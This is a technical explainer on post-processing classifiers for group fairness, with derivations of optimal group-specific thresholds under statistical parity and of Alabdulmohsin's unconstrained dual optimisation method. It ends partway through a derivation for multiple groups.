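# Post-processing for group fairness by unconstrained optimisation, compared with threshold rules

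## Scores, thresholds and group fairness criteria

Post-processing for group fairness changes the decisions of a trained classifier so that some rate, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, is equal across demographic groups. It leaves the classifier unchanged and adjusts only how its output is converted to a yes or a no, which can differ by group. This is needed because a classifier trained purely for accuracy will usually accept different groups at different rates, and will often make different kinds of mistake about them. The simplest remedy is to give each group its own cut-off. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) proposes a more recent remedy, which fits a small set of numbers, about one per group, by minimising a single function.

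### What a classifier outputs

Suppose a bank must accept or reject each loan applicant. A binary classifier uses the applicant's features $x$ (income, credit history and so on) to predict a label $Y$, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. Most classifiers compute a number, then compare it with a cut-off.

The ideal score would be the true conditional probability, $\eta(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$, which is the fraction who repay among all applicants with exactly these features. If that fraction is 0.7, a bank that accepts everyone with these features is wrong for about 30 in every 100, and one that rejects them all is wrong for about 70. Accepting is a mistake with probability $1-\eta(x)$ and rejecting is a mistake with probability $\eta(x)$, so accepting is the better choice exactly when $\eta(x) > 1/2$. Accepting only in that case minimises the chance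 of a mistake for each $x$, so no other rule can have a lower overall error. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) add in the textbook chapter *Classification* that the threshold of 1/2 depends on counting the two mistakes equally. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan should use a higher threshold.

Alabdulmohsin works with a score $f(x)$ that estimates $2\eta(x) - 1$, which makes the algebra easier. This scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 marks even odds. Because $2\eta(x) - 1 = \eta(x) - (1-\eta(x))$, it measures how much accepting the applicant, rather than rejecting them, lowers the chance of a mistake. At $\eta = 0.7$ it equals 0.4. At $\eta = 0.45$ it equals −0.1, so a bank that accepts such an applicant adds 0.1 to its expected number of mistakes compared with rejecting them. Departing from the most accurate decision adds little expected error for applicants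 whose values are near zero.

No bank knows $\eta$, and the score is only an estimate of it. One common check is calibration. Probability estimates are calibrated if they match observed repayment rates, so that, for example, about 70% of applicants with an estimate of 0.7 repay. A calibrated score can still be far from $\eta(x)$. If a bank gave every applicant the average repayment rate of their neighbourhood and ignored income and credit history, its estimates would be calibrated. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, use this case to show how something close to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing credit by district, can pass a calibration test while creditworthy people in high-risk neighbourhoods lose out.

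### Three criteria and one table

Suppose the bank's classifier has handled 100 applicants from each of two groups, with these results.

| | Would repay, accepted | Would repay, rejected | Would default, accepted | Would default, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 48 | 12 | 8 | 32 |
| Group B | 18 | 12 | 7 | 63 |

The classifier makes 20 mistakes in group A and 19 in group B, so the groups have similar overall accuracy. These figures are invented and slightly idealised, because a real lender seldom learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

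Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for a positive decision and $G$ for the group. The acceptance rate of group $k$ is $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=k)$, which comes to 56/100 for A and 25/100 for B. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, asks for these rates to be equal, or nearly so. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, state it with a slack $\varepsilon$:

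$$\max_k P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=k) - \min_k P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=k) \le \varepsilon.$$

The gap here is 0.31, so the classifier fails at any slack below that.

Equal opportunity compares only the people who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define it for two groups as

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

Each side is a true positive rate. In the table these rates are 48/60 = 0.8 and 18/30 = 0.6, so a creditworthy member of group B is less likely to get a loan. The bank could close this gap by lowering B's cut-off until it approved 24 of the group's 30 repayers, but it would also approve some extra defaulters.

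Equalised odds, from the same paper, keeps that condition and adds the matching one for people who would default:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, G=B).$$

These are the false positive rates, 8/40 = 0.2 for A and 7/70 = 0.1 for B, so the classifier fails here too.

The criteria generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning that they repay at different rates. If groups with base rates of 0.6 and 0.3 both had true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $s$, their acceptance rates would be $0.6t + 0.4s$ and $0.3t + 0.7s$. These are equal only if $t = s$, in which case the decision carries no information about who will repay.

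A perfect classifier would accept 60 applicants from A and 30 from B, which satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds but violates statistical parity by 30 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues count this against statistical parity. They also object that a bank could meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepted the same percentage of each.

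The loss from imposing a given fairness criterion depends on the data. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" gives an example using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and a hypothetical lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. With one cut-off for everybody, the lender kept 99.3% of the maximum profit. It kept 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under statistical parity.

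### Whether the rates should be equal

Nothing so far shows that a lender should equalise any of these rates, and some researchers think it is the wrong goal. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a much expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that enforcing such criteria can harm the people they are meant to protect.

The clearest example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues is diabetes screening. They used a survey of about 15,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk of diabetes, then applied a recommended rule of screening anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%. That rule selects 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans. To screen 75% of both groups, a health service would have to raise the cut-off to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for White Americans. This would leave some people in both groups worse off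 and nobody better off. An Asian American with a 2% risk would miss a worthwhile test, and a White American with a 1.2% risk would take one that isn't worth the trouble.

Economists call the underlying problem inframarginality. A cut-off decides what happens to people near it, at the margin, whereas acceptance and error rates average over everyone, including people far from it. Two groups can therefore face the same standard and still show different rates because their risk distributions differ. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every collection of smooth risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility satisfies statistical parity or equal false positive rates.

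Hardt and colleagues reply by considering who bears the burden of uncertainty. When a score predicts poorly for a group, its creditworthy members are hard to tell from the rest and may be refused loans. The credit data showed some sign of this. The scores predicted default less well for minority groups than for the white majority, and under a single cut-off black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying. Requiring equal true positive rates shifts the burden to the lender, who, unlike the applicants, can reduce it by collecting better data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two related views from philosophers. Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor applicant who would repay has trouble showing it. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it serves a disadvantaged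 group less accurately and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

These arguments take different things as given. The screening example takes the risk estimates as given and assumes that both kinds of mistake harm the same person, which seems right for diabetes. It applies only partly to lending, where the bank loses on a default and the creditworthy applicant loses on a refusal. Moving a cut-off can therefore shift a loss from one party to the other, whereas in the clinic it only creates one. Corbett-Davies and Goel grant that different lending standards for different groups might improve the long-run distribution of wealth, but they deny that the popular parity criteria would help anyone find the right standards. A looser standard also does not always favour the borrower, since a loan that ends in default damages a credit history, as Alabdulmohsin notes from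 earlier work.

Even those who favour a criterion mostly use it to flag possible unfairness, and Hardt and colleagues say outright that satisfying theirs does not prove a score is fair. They show why by constructing two scenarios. In the first, the most accurate score relies on group membership or on a stand-in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the second, it uses only income, which determines repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Most people would judge these two scores differently, but no criterion computed only from score, group and outcome can distinguish them, because those three quantities have the same joint distribution in both scenarios.

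The labels can also be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Black and white Americans who commit the same minor offence are often arrested at different rates, so a label that records arrests is a skewed measure of crime. Any such error affects equal opportunity and equalised odds, because both condition on the label. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects more broadly that formal criteria evaluate one decision in isolation, and that a model can meet them and still worsen existing oppression.

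Alabdulmohsin avoids the dispute by assuming that something outside the method, such as a law, has set the constraint. He then asks how best to meet it.

### Changing decisions after training

A developer who has to meet such a constraint can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting records or re-encoding features so that they carry less information about the group. In-processing changes the training itself, usually with a penalty or constraint on the gap between groups. Post-processing changes only what happens to the model's outputs, and it has had the least attention of the three. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues counted 56 publications on post-processing, 123 on pre-processing and 212 on in-processing.

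The case for post-processing is largely practical. Training a large neural network is expensive, and one well-known in-processing method, by Agarwal and colleagues, repeats the training many times. A firm that rents a model as an online service may be unable to retrain it, but can still submit cases and receive scores. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic observe that post-processing may then be the only option. Post-processing is also easy to revise. If a regulator tightens the permitted gap from 0.05 to 0.02, the firm refits a few numbers and leaves the model unchanged. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) report a large comparison of methods that favoured post-processing, and add that a single implementation works with any model that produces scores.

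The decision rule is limited to two inputs, the score and the group. Two applicants from the same group with the same score get the same decision, or the same odds if the rule is randomised, however else they differ. The rule cannot recover information that is missing from the score, so Hardt and colleagues advise developers to invest in better features and more data first, and to post-process only when that is no longer possible. The rule also requires each applicant's group, which the law sometimes forbids a decision-maker to use.

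A bank with 10,000 applicants has 10,000 acceptance probabilities to set, and the fairness constraint links the probabilities of all applicants in a group. Alabdulmohsin's method instead minimises a function of a few variables, about one per group, which can take any value. The fairness requirement is built into the terms of the function, so no separate constraint is needed. These few variables could plausibly give the optimal constrained rule, which has the lowest error among all rules that satisfy the criterion, because that rule is little more than a cut-off for each group.

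## The most accurate rule under a parity constraint

Statistical parity constrains how many members of each group a bank accepts, but not which ones. The rule with the lowest error gives each group its own cut-off on the true conditional probability and accepts everyone above it. A short proof shows this and also yields an equation relating the cut-offs.

### Deriving the cut-offs

Let $h(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, be the probability that a rule accepts an applicant with features $x$. Assume that the features include the group, so that $\eta(x)$ already reflects any difference in repayment between groups. The rule's error is

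$$E[h(x)(1-\eta(x)) + (1-h(x))\,\eta(x)] = E[\eta(x)] - E[h(x)(2\eta(x)-1)].$$

The overall repayment rate, $E[\eta(x)]$, does not depend on the rule, so minimising error means maximising $E[h(x)(2\eta(x)-1)]$. Without a constraint, the bank can consider each applicant separately and accept whenever $2\eta(x)-1$ is positive, that is, whenever $\eta(x)$ is above 1/2.

Parity links the applicants, because accepting more people from group A now means accepting more from group B as well. A multiplier separates them again. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two acceptance rates and $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the groups' shares of the population, and charge the bank a price $\lambda$ for the gap between the rates. The bank then maximises

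$$E[h(x)(2\eta(x)-1)] - \lambda\,(r_A - r_B).$$

One extra acceptance moves the rate of a small group more than that of a large one, so the price per person is $\lambda/p_A$ in group A and $\lambda/p_B$ in group B. An applicant from A contributes $h(x)\,(2\eta(x)-1-\lambda/p_A)$ to the total, and an applicant from B contributes $h(x)\,(2\eta(x)-1+\lambda/p_B)$. The bank does best by accepting exactly those applicants for whom the bracket is positive. This gives the cut-offs

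$$t_A = \frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2p_A}, \qquad t_B = \frac12 - \frac{\lambda}{2p_B}.$$

Suppose that A has the higher acceptance rate when $\lambda = 0$. As $\lambda$ rises, A's cut-off goes up and B's comes down, until the two rates meet. (If many applicants share the value of $\eta$ at a cut-off, the rates can jump past each other, and the bank must then accept some of those applicants at random.)

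No other rule with equal rates has a lower error than the threshold rule $h$. Let $g$ be another such rule. The gap is zero for both rules, so the penalty is zero and the penalised objective equals $E[g(x)(2\eta(x)-1)]$ for $g$ and $E[h(x)(2\eta(x)-1)]$ for $h$. The threshold rule maximises this objective over all rules, including random ones and ones that use every feature, so $g$ cannot have a lower error.

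### How the cut-offs balance

The two formulas give $p_A(2t_A-1) = \lambda$ and $p_B(2t_B-1) = -\lambda$. Adding them removes the multiplier:

$$p_A(2t_A - 1) + p_B(2t_B - 1) = 0.$$

At the most accurate common acceptance rate, the average of the cut-offs, weighted by group size, is 1/2. Suppose the bank raises the common rate slightly. The newly accepted applicants are right at the cut-offs. Each one from A changes the expected number of correct decisions by $2t_A-1$, and each one from B changes it by $2t_B-1$. At the best common rate these changes cancel in total, so if $t_A$ is above 1/2, accepting more people from A is a gain and accepting more from B is a loss. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, reach the same condition for judges who decide whether to detain defendants before trial. If detaining someone does a fraction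 $c$ of the harm of one violent crime, the marginal person detained should have probability $c$ of committing one. Counting both kinds of mistake equally corresponds to $c = 1/2$.

For any other $c$, the weighted average of the cut-offs is $c$. The lender in the credit-score study by Hardt and colleagues breaks even at a repayment probability of 82%, so its best parity cut-offs, expressed as repayment probabilities, should have a weighted average of 0.82 across the four racial groups.

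With more than two groups, each group $k$ has a multiplier $\lambda_k$ on the difference between its rate and the common rate. The multipliers must sum to zero, since otherwise the bank could improve the Lagrangian by shifting the common rate. The cut-offs are $t_k = 1/2 + \lambda_k/(2p_k)$, so the terms $p_k(2t_k-1)$ again sum to zero. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026), the model predicts a number instead of making a yes-or-no decision, and parity must hold at several fixed levels of the prediction. The multipliers at each level also sum to zero across groups.

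The cut-off therefore moves furthest for small groups. If A makes up 80% of applicants and B 20%, B's cut-off moves four times as far from 1/2 as A's. This closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, because changing one person's decision moves B's rate four times as much as it would move A's.

### An example with uniform scores

Take two groups of equal size. In group A, $\eta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in group B between 0 and 0.6. With a cut-off of 1/2 for everyone, the bank accepts half of A and one sixth of B.

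With a cut-off of $t_A$ for group A and $t_B$ for group B, the bank accepts a share $1-t_A$ of group A and $1-t_B/0.6$ of group B. Equal rates therefore require $t_B = 0.6\,t_A$. With groups of equal size, the balance condition becomes $t_A + t_B = 1$, so $1.6\,t_A = 1$. This gives $t_A = 0.625$ and $t_B = 0.375$, and both acceptance rates are 0.375.

The error of the single cut-off is 0.25 in A and 0.2833 in B, or 0.2667 overall. Raising A's cut-off to 0.625 rejects people whose $\eta$ lies between 0.5 and 0.625, and each rejection adds $2\eta-1$ to the expected number of mistakes. Averaged over the group, this raises A's error by $0.125^2 = 0.0156$. In B the same calculation gives an increase of $0.125^2/0.6 = 0.0260$, which is larger because B's applicants are concentrated in a shorter range. The average of the two increases is 0.0208, so the overall error rises to 0.2875.

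The table compares this rule with other ways of setting the cut-offs.

| Rule | Cut-off in A | Cut-off in B | Rate in A | Rate in B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.2667 |
| Parity at B's original rate | 0.833 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.3222 |
| Parity at the original overall rate | 0.667 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.2889 |
| Parity at the best rate | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.2875 |
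| Parity at A's original rate | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3000 |
| Slack of 0.1 | 0.5875 | 0.4125 | 0.4125 | 0.3125 | 0.2769 |

All four parity rules use group cut-offs, but their errors differ considerably, so using thresholds is not enough to make a rule optimal. Keeping the total number of acceptances unchanged is a natural choice, and *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses it in a version of the diabetes-screening example. In the uniform example, this choice is only slightly less accurate than the best rate, but the balance condition generally gives a different rate.

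The last row allows a gap of up to 0.1. The derivation is almost the same, except that the bank raises $\lambda$ only until the gap has shrunk to the slack. The cut-offs still balance. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) sets up the same kind of problem with two multipliers, one for each direction in which the gap could exceed the slack. In the uniform example, a slack of 0.1 removes about half of the error that exact parity adds, although it leaves less than a third of the original gap. At exact parity $\lambda$ is 0.125, so the error initially falls by 0.125 per unit of slack.

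Error generally rises fastest as the last part of the gap is closed. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, proved that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the required level of fairness, for any distribution and for a family of criteria that includes the difference in acceptance rates.

The loss can be larger on real data. Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared rules that detain 30% of them. A single risk cut-off would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Equal detention rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained would have been released under the single cut-off. Part of this loss might disappear if the common rate could differ from 30%, but the number of people in jail would then change too.

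### Who proved the result, and under what assumptions

The argument above and all the theorems behind it assume that $\eta$ is known exactly. The theorems differ in which distributions and how many groups they allow, and in how much they establish about the cut-offs.

In 2016 Hardt and colleagues showed that the search can be limited to rules that use only $\eta$ and the group. Their result covers any loss function and any criterion that depends only on the label, the group and the decision. Given a rule that uses all of an applicant's features, we can build a new rule that picks a random person from the same group with the same $\eta$. The applicant then receives the decision the original rule makes for that person. Repayment depends on the features only through $\eta$, so the joint distribution of label, group and decision does not change. The new rule therefore uses only $\eta$ and the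 group, and has the same error and fairness as the original. This argument needs no assumption about how $\eta$ is distributed, but the resulting rule could accept people in the middle of the range of $\eta$ and reject those at the top. In their credit study, Hardt and colleagues remark that the most profitable rule under each criterion uses thresholds, but they do not prove this for parity.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that the best rule under this constraint applies a threshold to $\eta$ in each group. For any fixed common rate, the best rule selects the people with the highest $\eta$ in each group, since replacing one of them with someone lower can only make the rule worse. As the rate rises, the rule reaches people with lower and lower $\eta$, so its benefit grows more and more slowly and there is a single best rate. The theorem assumes that $\eta$ has a strictly positive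 density on the whole interval from 0 to 1. No single value of $\eta$ then has positive probability, so a cut-off can achieve any rate exactly, and the distribution has no gaps, so the best rule is unique. The researchers call this a fairly weak condition, since a tiny amount of smoothing makes any distribution satisfy it, but it fails whenever a model sorts people into a few risk bands. The theorem also does not give the threshold values.

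Menon and Williamson gave a formula for two groups without assuming a density. They add a fairness penalty with weight $\lambda$ to the error instead of imposing a constraint. When the group is among the features, the cut-offs are $c - \lambda\bar{c}$ for one group and $c + \lambda(1-\bar{c})$ for the other, where $c$ is the cost parameter for the decision and $\bar{c}$ a similar parameter for the fairness measure. If $\bar{c}$ is the second group's share of the population, the penalty is a multiple of the gap in acceptance rates, and the weighted average of the cut-offs is $c$, as the balance condition requires. The user must still tune $\lambda$ until the gap is small enough. If many people have $\eta$ exactly at a cut-off, no value of $\lambda$ guarantees parity by itself, because the formula allows any decision for them.

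In 2020, Alabdulmohsin presented his Theorem 1 as extending the result by Corbett-Davies and colleagues in two ways. It drops the density assumption by allowing random decisions at the threshold, and it covers any affine constraint, meaning any requirement that a weighted average of the decisions in a given part of the population equal a fixed number. Its main condition is that some rule that accepts everyone with the same probability satisfies all the constraints, and statistical parity easily meets this condition.

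The most explicit formulas come from Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*. For two groups and any permitted gap, they derive the cut-offs $1/2 \pm t/(2p)$, where $p$ is the share of the group concerned. They define $t$ directly in terms of the permitted gap, so it needs no tuning. They make no assumption about the distribution and specify how to randomise at the cut-offs. Their proof relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests. The lemma is relevant because detecting as many true effects as possible under a limit on false alarms has the same structure as maximising accuracy under a limit on the gap.

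A more general paper by the same researchers, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, largely replaces that one. Its main theorem assumes that densities exist, and an appendix removes this assumption. The paper covers exact parity among many groups, where the multipliers sum to zero as above. It leaves approximate parity among many groups for later work, because it is hard to know in advance which gaps will reach the permitted limit under the best rule.

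The general theorem in the 2024 paper gives the correct parity formula, but the corollary for specific criteria omits a factor of 2 in the denominator. In the uniform example, the corollary would give cut-offs of 0.75 and 0.25, and acceptance rates of 0.25 and 0.583, which are far from equal.

### Testing Theorem 1

Theorem 1 also contains a slip, which matters more because the theorem is Alabdulmohsin's justification for his algorithm. He divides the population into subsets $X_k$, which he calls groups, such as job applicants from different countries. He may also single out a sensitive class, such as women. One of his criteria requires equal acceptance rates across the subsets, and the other requires equal rates for women and men within each subset. The constraint for a subset has the form $E[w_k(x)\,h(x) \mid x \in X_k] = b_k$. The weight $w_k(x)$ may vary from person to person, but the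 theorem as worded gives one threshold for each subset.

The uniform example shows that this is not always true. If the whole population is one subset and group A is the sensitive class, parity between A and B is the constraint $E[w(x)\,h(x)] = 0$, with $w(x) = 1/2$ for members of A and $-1/2$ for members of B. Accepting everyone with the same probability satisfies this constraint, so the theorem applies. But a single threshold for the whole population gives the two groups equal acceptance rates only if the bank accepts everybody or nobody. Accepting nobody has the lower error of the two, 0.4, whereas the optimal constrained rule has an error of 0.2875.

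The proof, however, leads to the correct rule. Alabdulmohsin attaches a multiplier $\mu$ to the constraint, adds a small smoothing term and lets it shrink to zero. Apart from ties, the resulting rule accepts when

$$2\eta(x) - 1 > \mu\, w(x).$$

This is a cut-off on $\eta$ at $(1+\mu\,w(x))/2$, which depends on the weight. With $\mu = 0.5$, it equals 0.625 in group A and 0.375 in group B, as before. The error is therefore in the wording of the theorem and does not affect the algorithm, whose decision rule uses two cut-offs within each subset, one for the sensitive class and one for everyone else.

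People with the same weight face the same cut-off. People with different weights can also share a cut-off if the weight is a linear function of $\eta$, because the inequality may then rearrange into a fixed cut-off, as it does for equal opportunity. Otherwise the cut-off can differ between applicants. Menon and Williamson found this for a bank that does not know an applicant's group and must use the probability of membership given the other features. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) derives similar person-by-person corrections for several sensitive features.

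The theorem is correct as worded for equal acceptance rates across the subsets. The weight is 1 for everybody, so each subset has one threshold. But the right-hand side of the constraint is then the common acceptance rate, which someone has to choose beforehand. The theorem gives the most accurate rule at that rate, even if the rate is a poor choice. In the uniform example, a bank that fixed the rate at 0.5 would get cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.3 and an error of 0.3. It would need the balance condition to find the better rate of 0.375.

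## From a constrained problem to a few fitted numbers

The best parity rule is a cut-off in each group, and a bank has to find those cut-offs from a sample of applicants, using each applicant's score and group. Alabdulmohsin derives his function of a few variables from a constrained problem with one unknown per applicant.

### The constrained problem

Let $f_i$ be the score of applicant $i$ and $h_i$ the probability of accepting them. The method minimises

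$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\gamma}{2}h_i^2 - f_i h_i\right)$$

subject to $0 \le h_i \le 1$ for every applicant and an average $h_i$ of $\rho$ in every group. Here $\rho$ is the target rate and $\gamma$ is a small positive number chosen in advance, such as 0.1.

The term $-f_i h_i$ represents accuracy. If the scores are right, minimising its sum minimises the expected number of mistakes, as in the previous section. The sum weights each changed decision by the score, so minimising it is not quite the same as changing as few of the classifier's decisions as possible, which is how Alabdulmohsin and Lucic describe it. In the uniform example from the previous section, the single cut-off accepts half of A and a sixth of B. Moving both groups to any common rate between a sixth and a half changes the decision for one sixth of all applicants, so the number of changes is no reason to prefer one of these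 rates to another, but the sum of $f_i h_i$ is.

The quadratic term makes the objective strictly convex, so exactly one set of probabilities is best. It also causes some random decisions near the cut-off. Completing the square shows its effect:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}h_i^2 - f_i h_i = \frac{\gamma}{2}\left(h_i - \frac{f_i}{\gamma}\right)^2 - \frac{f_i^2}{2\gamma}.$$

The last term does not depend on the decision, so the method picks the set of probabilities closest to $f_i/\gamma$ in squared distance among those that satisfy parity. Vancompernolle Vromman, Courtain and colleagues propose a related method. It keeps the new probabilities as close as possible to the classifier's original ones, using a distance that interpolates between absolute and squared differences.

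A standard solver could handle the constrained problem directly, but it would return probabilities only for the applicants in the sample. The dual problem gives a rule that applies to anyone with a score, including new applicants.

### Removing the constraints

Once $\rho$ is fixed, no constraint links one group to another, so the bank can solve the problem separately for each. For one group, the Lagrangian attaches a multiplier to every constraint:

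$$L = \sum_i \left[\frac{\gamma}{2}h_i^2 - f_i h_i + \theta(h_i - \rho) + a_i(h_i - 1) - b_i h_i\right], \qquad a_i, b_i \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\theta$ penalises or rewards accepting people from this group. It can have either sign, because the group may need fewer acceptances or more. The multipliers $a_i$ and $b_i$ enforce the upper and lower limits on each probability.

For any choice of multipliers, the minimum of $L$ over all real $h_i$ is at most the constrained minimum, because when the probabilities satisfy the constraints, the $\theta$ terms sum to zero and the last two terms can only lower the total. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this lower bound as high as possible. Under strong duality, the highest lower bound equals the constrained minimum, so the bank can solve the dual instead.

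Both papers justify strong duality by Slater's condition. For a convex problem like this one, the condition requires only that some solution satisfies the equality constraints and lies strictly inside the limits. Accepting each applicant with probability $\rho$ is useless as a lending policy, but it meets this requirement if $\rho$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

To minimise $L$, set its derivative with respect to $h_i$ to zero, which gives

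$$\gamma h_i = f_i - \theta - a_i + b_i.$$

Substituting this back turns $L$ into $-\sum_i \left[\frac{\gamma}{2}h_i^2 + \rho\theta + a_i\right]$, so maximising the lower bound means minimising the sum without the minus sign. The multiplier $b_i$ does not appear in that sum. It matters only because it cannot be negative, which means that $a_i$ must be at least $f_i - \theta - \gamma h_i$. Since $a_i$ adds to the sum, the best choice is the smallest one allowed, which is that quantity if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Writing $[z]^+$ for the larger of $z$ and 0, this leaves

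$$\min_{\theta,\,h}\ \sum_i \left(\frac{\gamma}{2}h_i^2 + \rho\theta + [f_i - \theta - \gamma h_i]^+\right).$$

This is the unconstrained problem in the title of Alabdulmohsin's paper. It still has one unknown per applicant, but each can now take any real value.

The last step removes the $h_i$. Let $w = f_i - \theta$ be the adjusted score. For a given $\theta$, each $h_i$ only has to minimise $\frac{\gamma}{2}h_i^2 + [w - \gamma h_i]^+$, and there are three cases. If $w \le 0$, the best value is 0. If $w \ge \gamma$, it is 1. In between, it is $w/\gamma$, the point where the bracket reaches zero. The decision rule is therefore

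$$h_i = \frac{f_i - \theta}{\gamma}, \text{ clipped to } [0, 1],$$

where clipping replaces negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The minimiser stays between 0 and 1 even though the constraints that required this are gone.

Putting these values back gives a function of the adjustment alone. Per applicant, it is

$$F(\theta) = \rho\theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \xi_\gamma(f_i - \theta), \qquad \xi_\gamma(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & w \le 0 \\ w^2/(2\gamma) & 0 < w < \gamma \\ w - \gamma/2 & w \ge \gamma, \end{cases}$$

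where $n$ is the number of applicants in the group. The function $\xi_\gamma$ is a smoothed hinge. It is zero for negative values, then follows a parabola over a width of $\gamma$, then rises in a straight line with slope 1. The pieces join without a kink, so ordinary gradient methods work on it.

The slope of $\xi_\gamma$ at $f_i - \theta$ is exactly $h_i$, so

$$F'(\theta) = \rho - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i.$$

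The slope of $F$ is the target rate minus the group's current acceptance rate. The slope is zero at the minimum, so the group meets the target and the method enforces parity without a separate constraint. As $\gamma$ shrinks, the adjustment approaches the quantile of the group's scores that a share $\rho$ of the group exceeds.

We can check the result on four applicants with scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.25 and −0.4, taking $\rho = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. With $\theta = 0.225$, the adjusted scores are 0.375, 0.075, 0.025 and −0.625, and the acceptance probabilities are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.5, as required. The original objective is then $0.08125 - 0.8875 = -0.80625$. In the dual, the four $\rho\theta$ terms add up to 0.45 and the four values of $\xi_\gamma$ to 0.35625, for a total of 0.80625. The lower bound is therefore −0.80625, which equals the constrained minimum.

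### A version that finds the common rate

The derivation above assumes that someone has supplied $\rho$. The first version in Alabdulmohsin's 2020 paper avoids this assumption by constraining the covariance between the decision and membership of a sensitive class. It works for a binary attribute.

Groups A and B make up shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the sample. The weight $w_i$ is $1 - p_A$ for members of A and $-p_A$ for members of B, and the constraint is $\sum_i w_i h_i = 0$. The average of $w_i h_i$ is $p_A p_B (r_A - r_B)$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the groups' acceptance rates, so it is zero exactly when the rates are equal.

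The same elimination now leaves a single multiplier, $m$, in place of one adjustment per group. The function to minimise is the average of $\xi_\gamma(f_i - m w_i)$, and the rule is $(f_i - m w_i)/\gamma$ clipped to $[0,1]$. The two adjustments are therefore

$$\theta_A = m\,p_B, \qquad \theta_B = -m\,p_A.$$

It follows that $p_A\theta_A + p_B\theta_B = 0$ for every $m$. When $\gamma$ is close to zero, a group's cut-off on $\eta$ is $t = (1+\theta)/2$, so this equation is the balance condition from the previous section. The covariance version always satisfies it and only has to find the $m$ that makes the rates equal. In the uniform example that is $m = 0.5$, which gives adjustments of 0.25 and −0.25 and therefore the optimal cut-offs.

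When the width is positive, the match is only approximate because the quadratic term slightly penalises every acceptance. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the adjustments in the uniform example become 0.2625 and −0.2625, and the common rate is 0.344 instead of 0.375.

The covariance version enforces parity within each of several subsets of the population by fitting one multiplier per subset. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic let the covariance differ from zero by up to $\varepsilon$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by $p_A p_B$ gives the largest permitted gap between rates. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 permits a gap of 4 percentage points between groups of equal size, but about 11 points if one group is a tenth of the population.

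### A version for any number of groups

The Randomized Threshold Optimizer (RTO) handles $K$ groups by giving them all the same target rate, $\rho$. Alabdulmohsin proposed a similar version in 2020 that required exact parity and fixed $\rho$ at what he writes as $E[f(x)]$. This presumably means the average of the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, since the average score can be negative and is −0.2 in the uniform example. In 2021, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic made $\rho$ tunable and allowed a gap of up to $\varepsilon$ between the highest and lowest rates.

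They allow the gap by keeping each group's rate within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\rho$. Each group then has two multipliers, neither of which can be negative. One, $\lambda_k$, applies when the rate would otherwise be too high, and the other, $\mu_k$, when it would be too low. The adjustment is their difference, $\theta_k = \lambda_k - \mu_k$, and the function for one group is

$$\rho(\lambda_k - \mu_k) + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}(\lambda_k + \mu_k) + \text{the group's average of } \xi_\gamma\big(f_i - (\lambda_k - \mu_k)\big).$$

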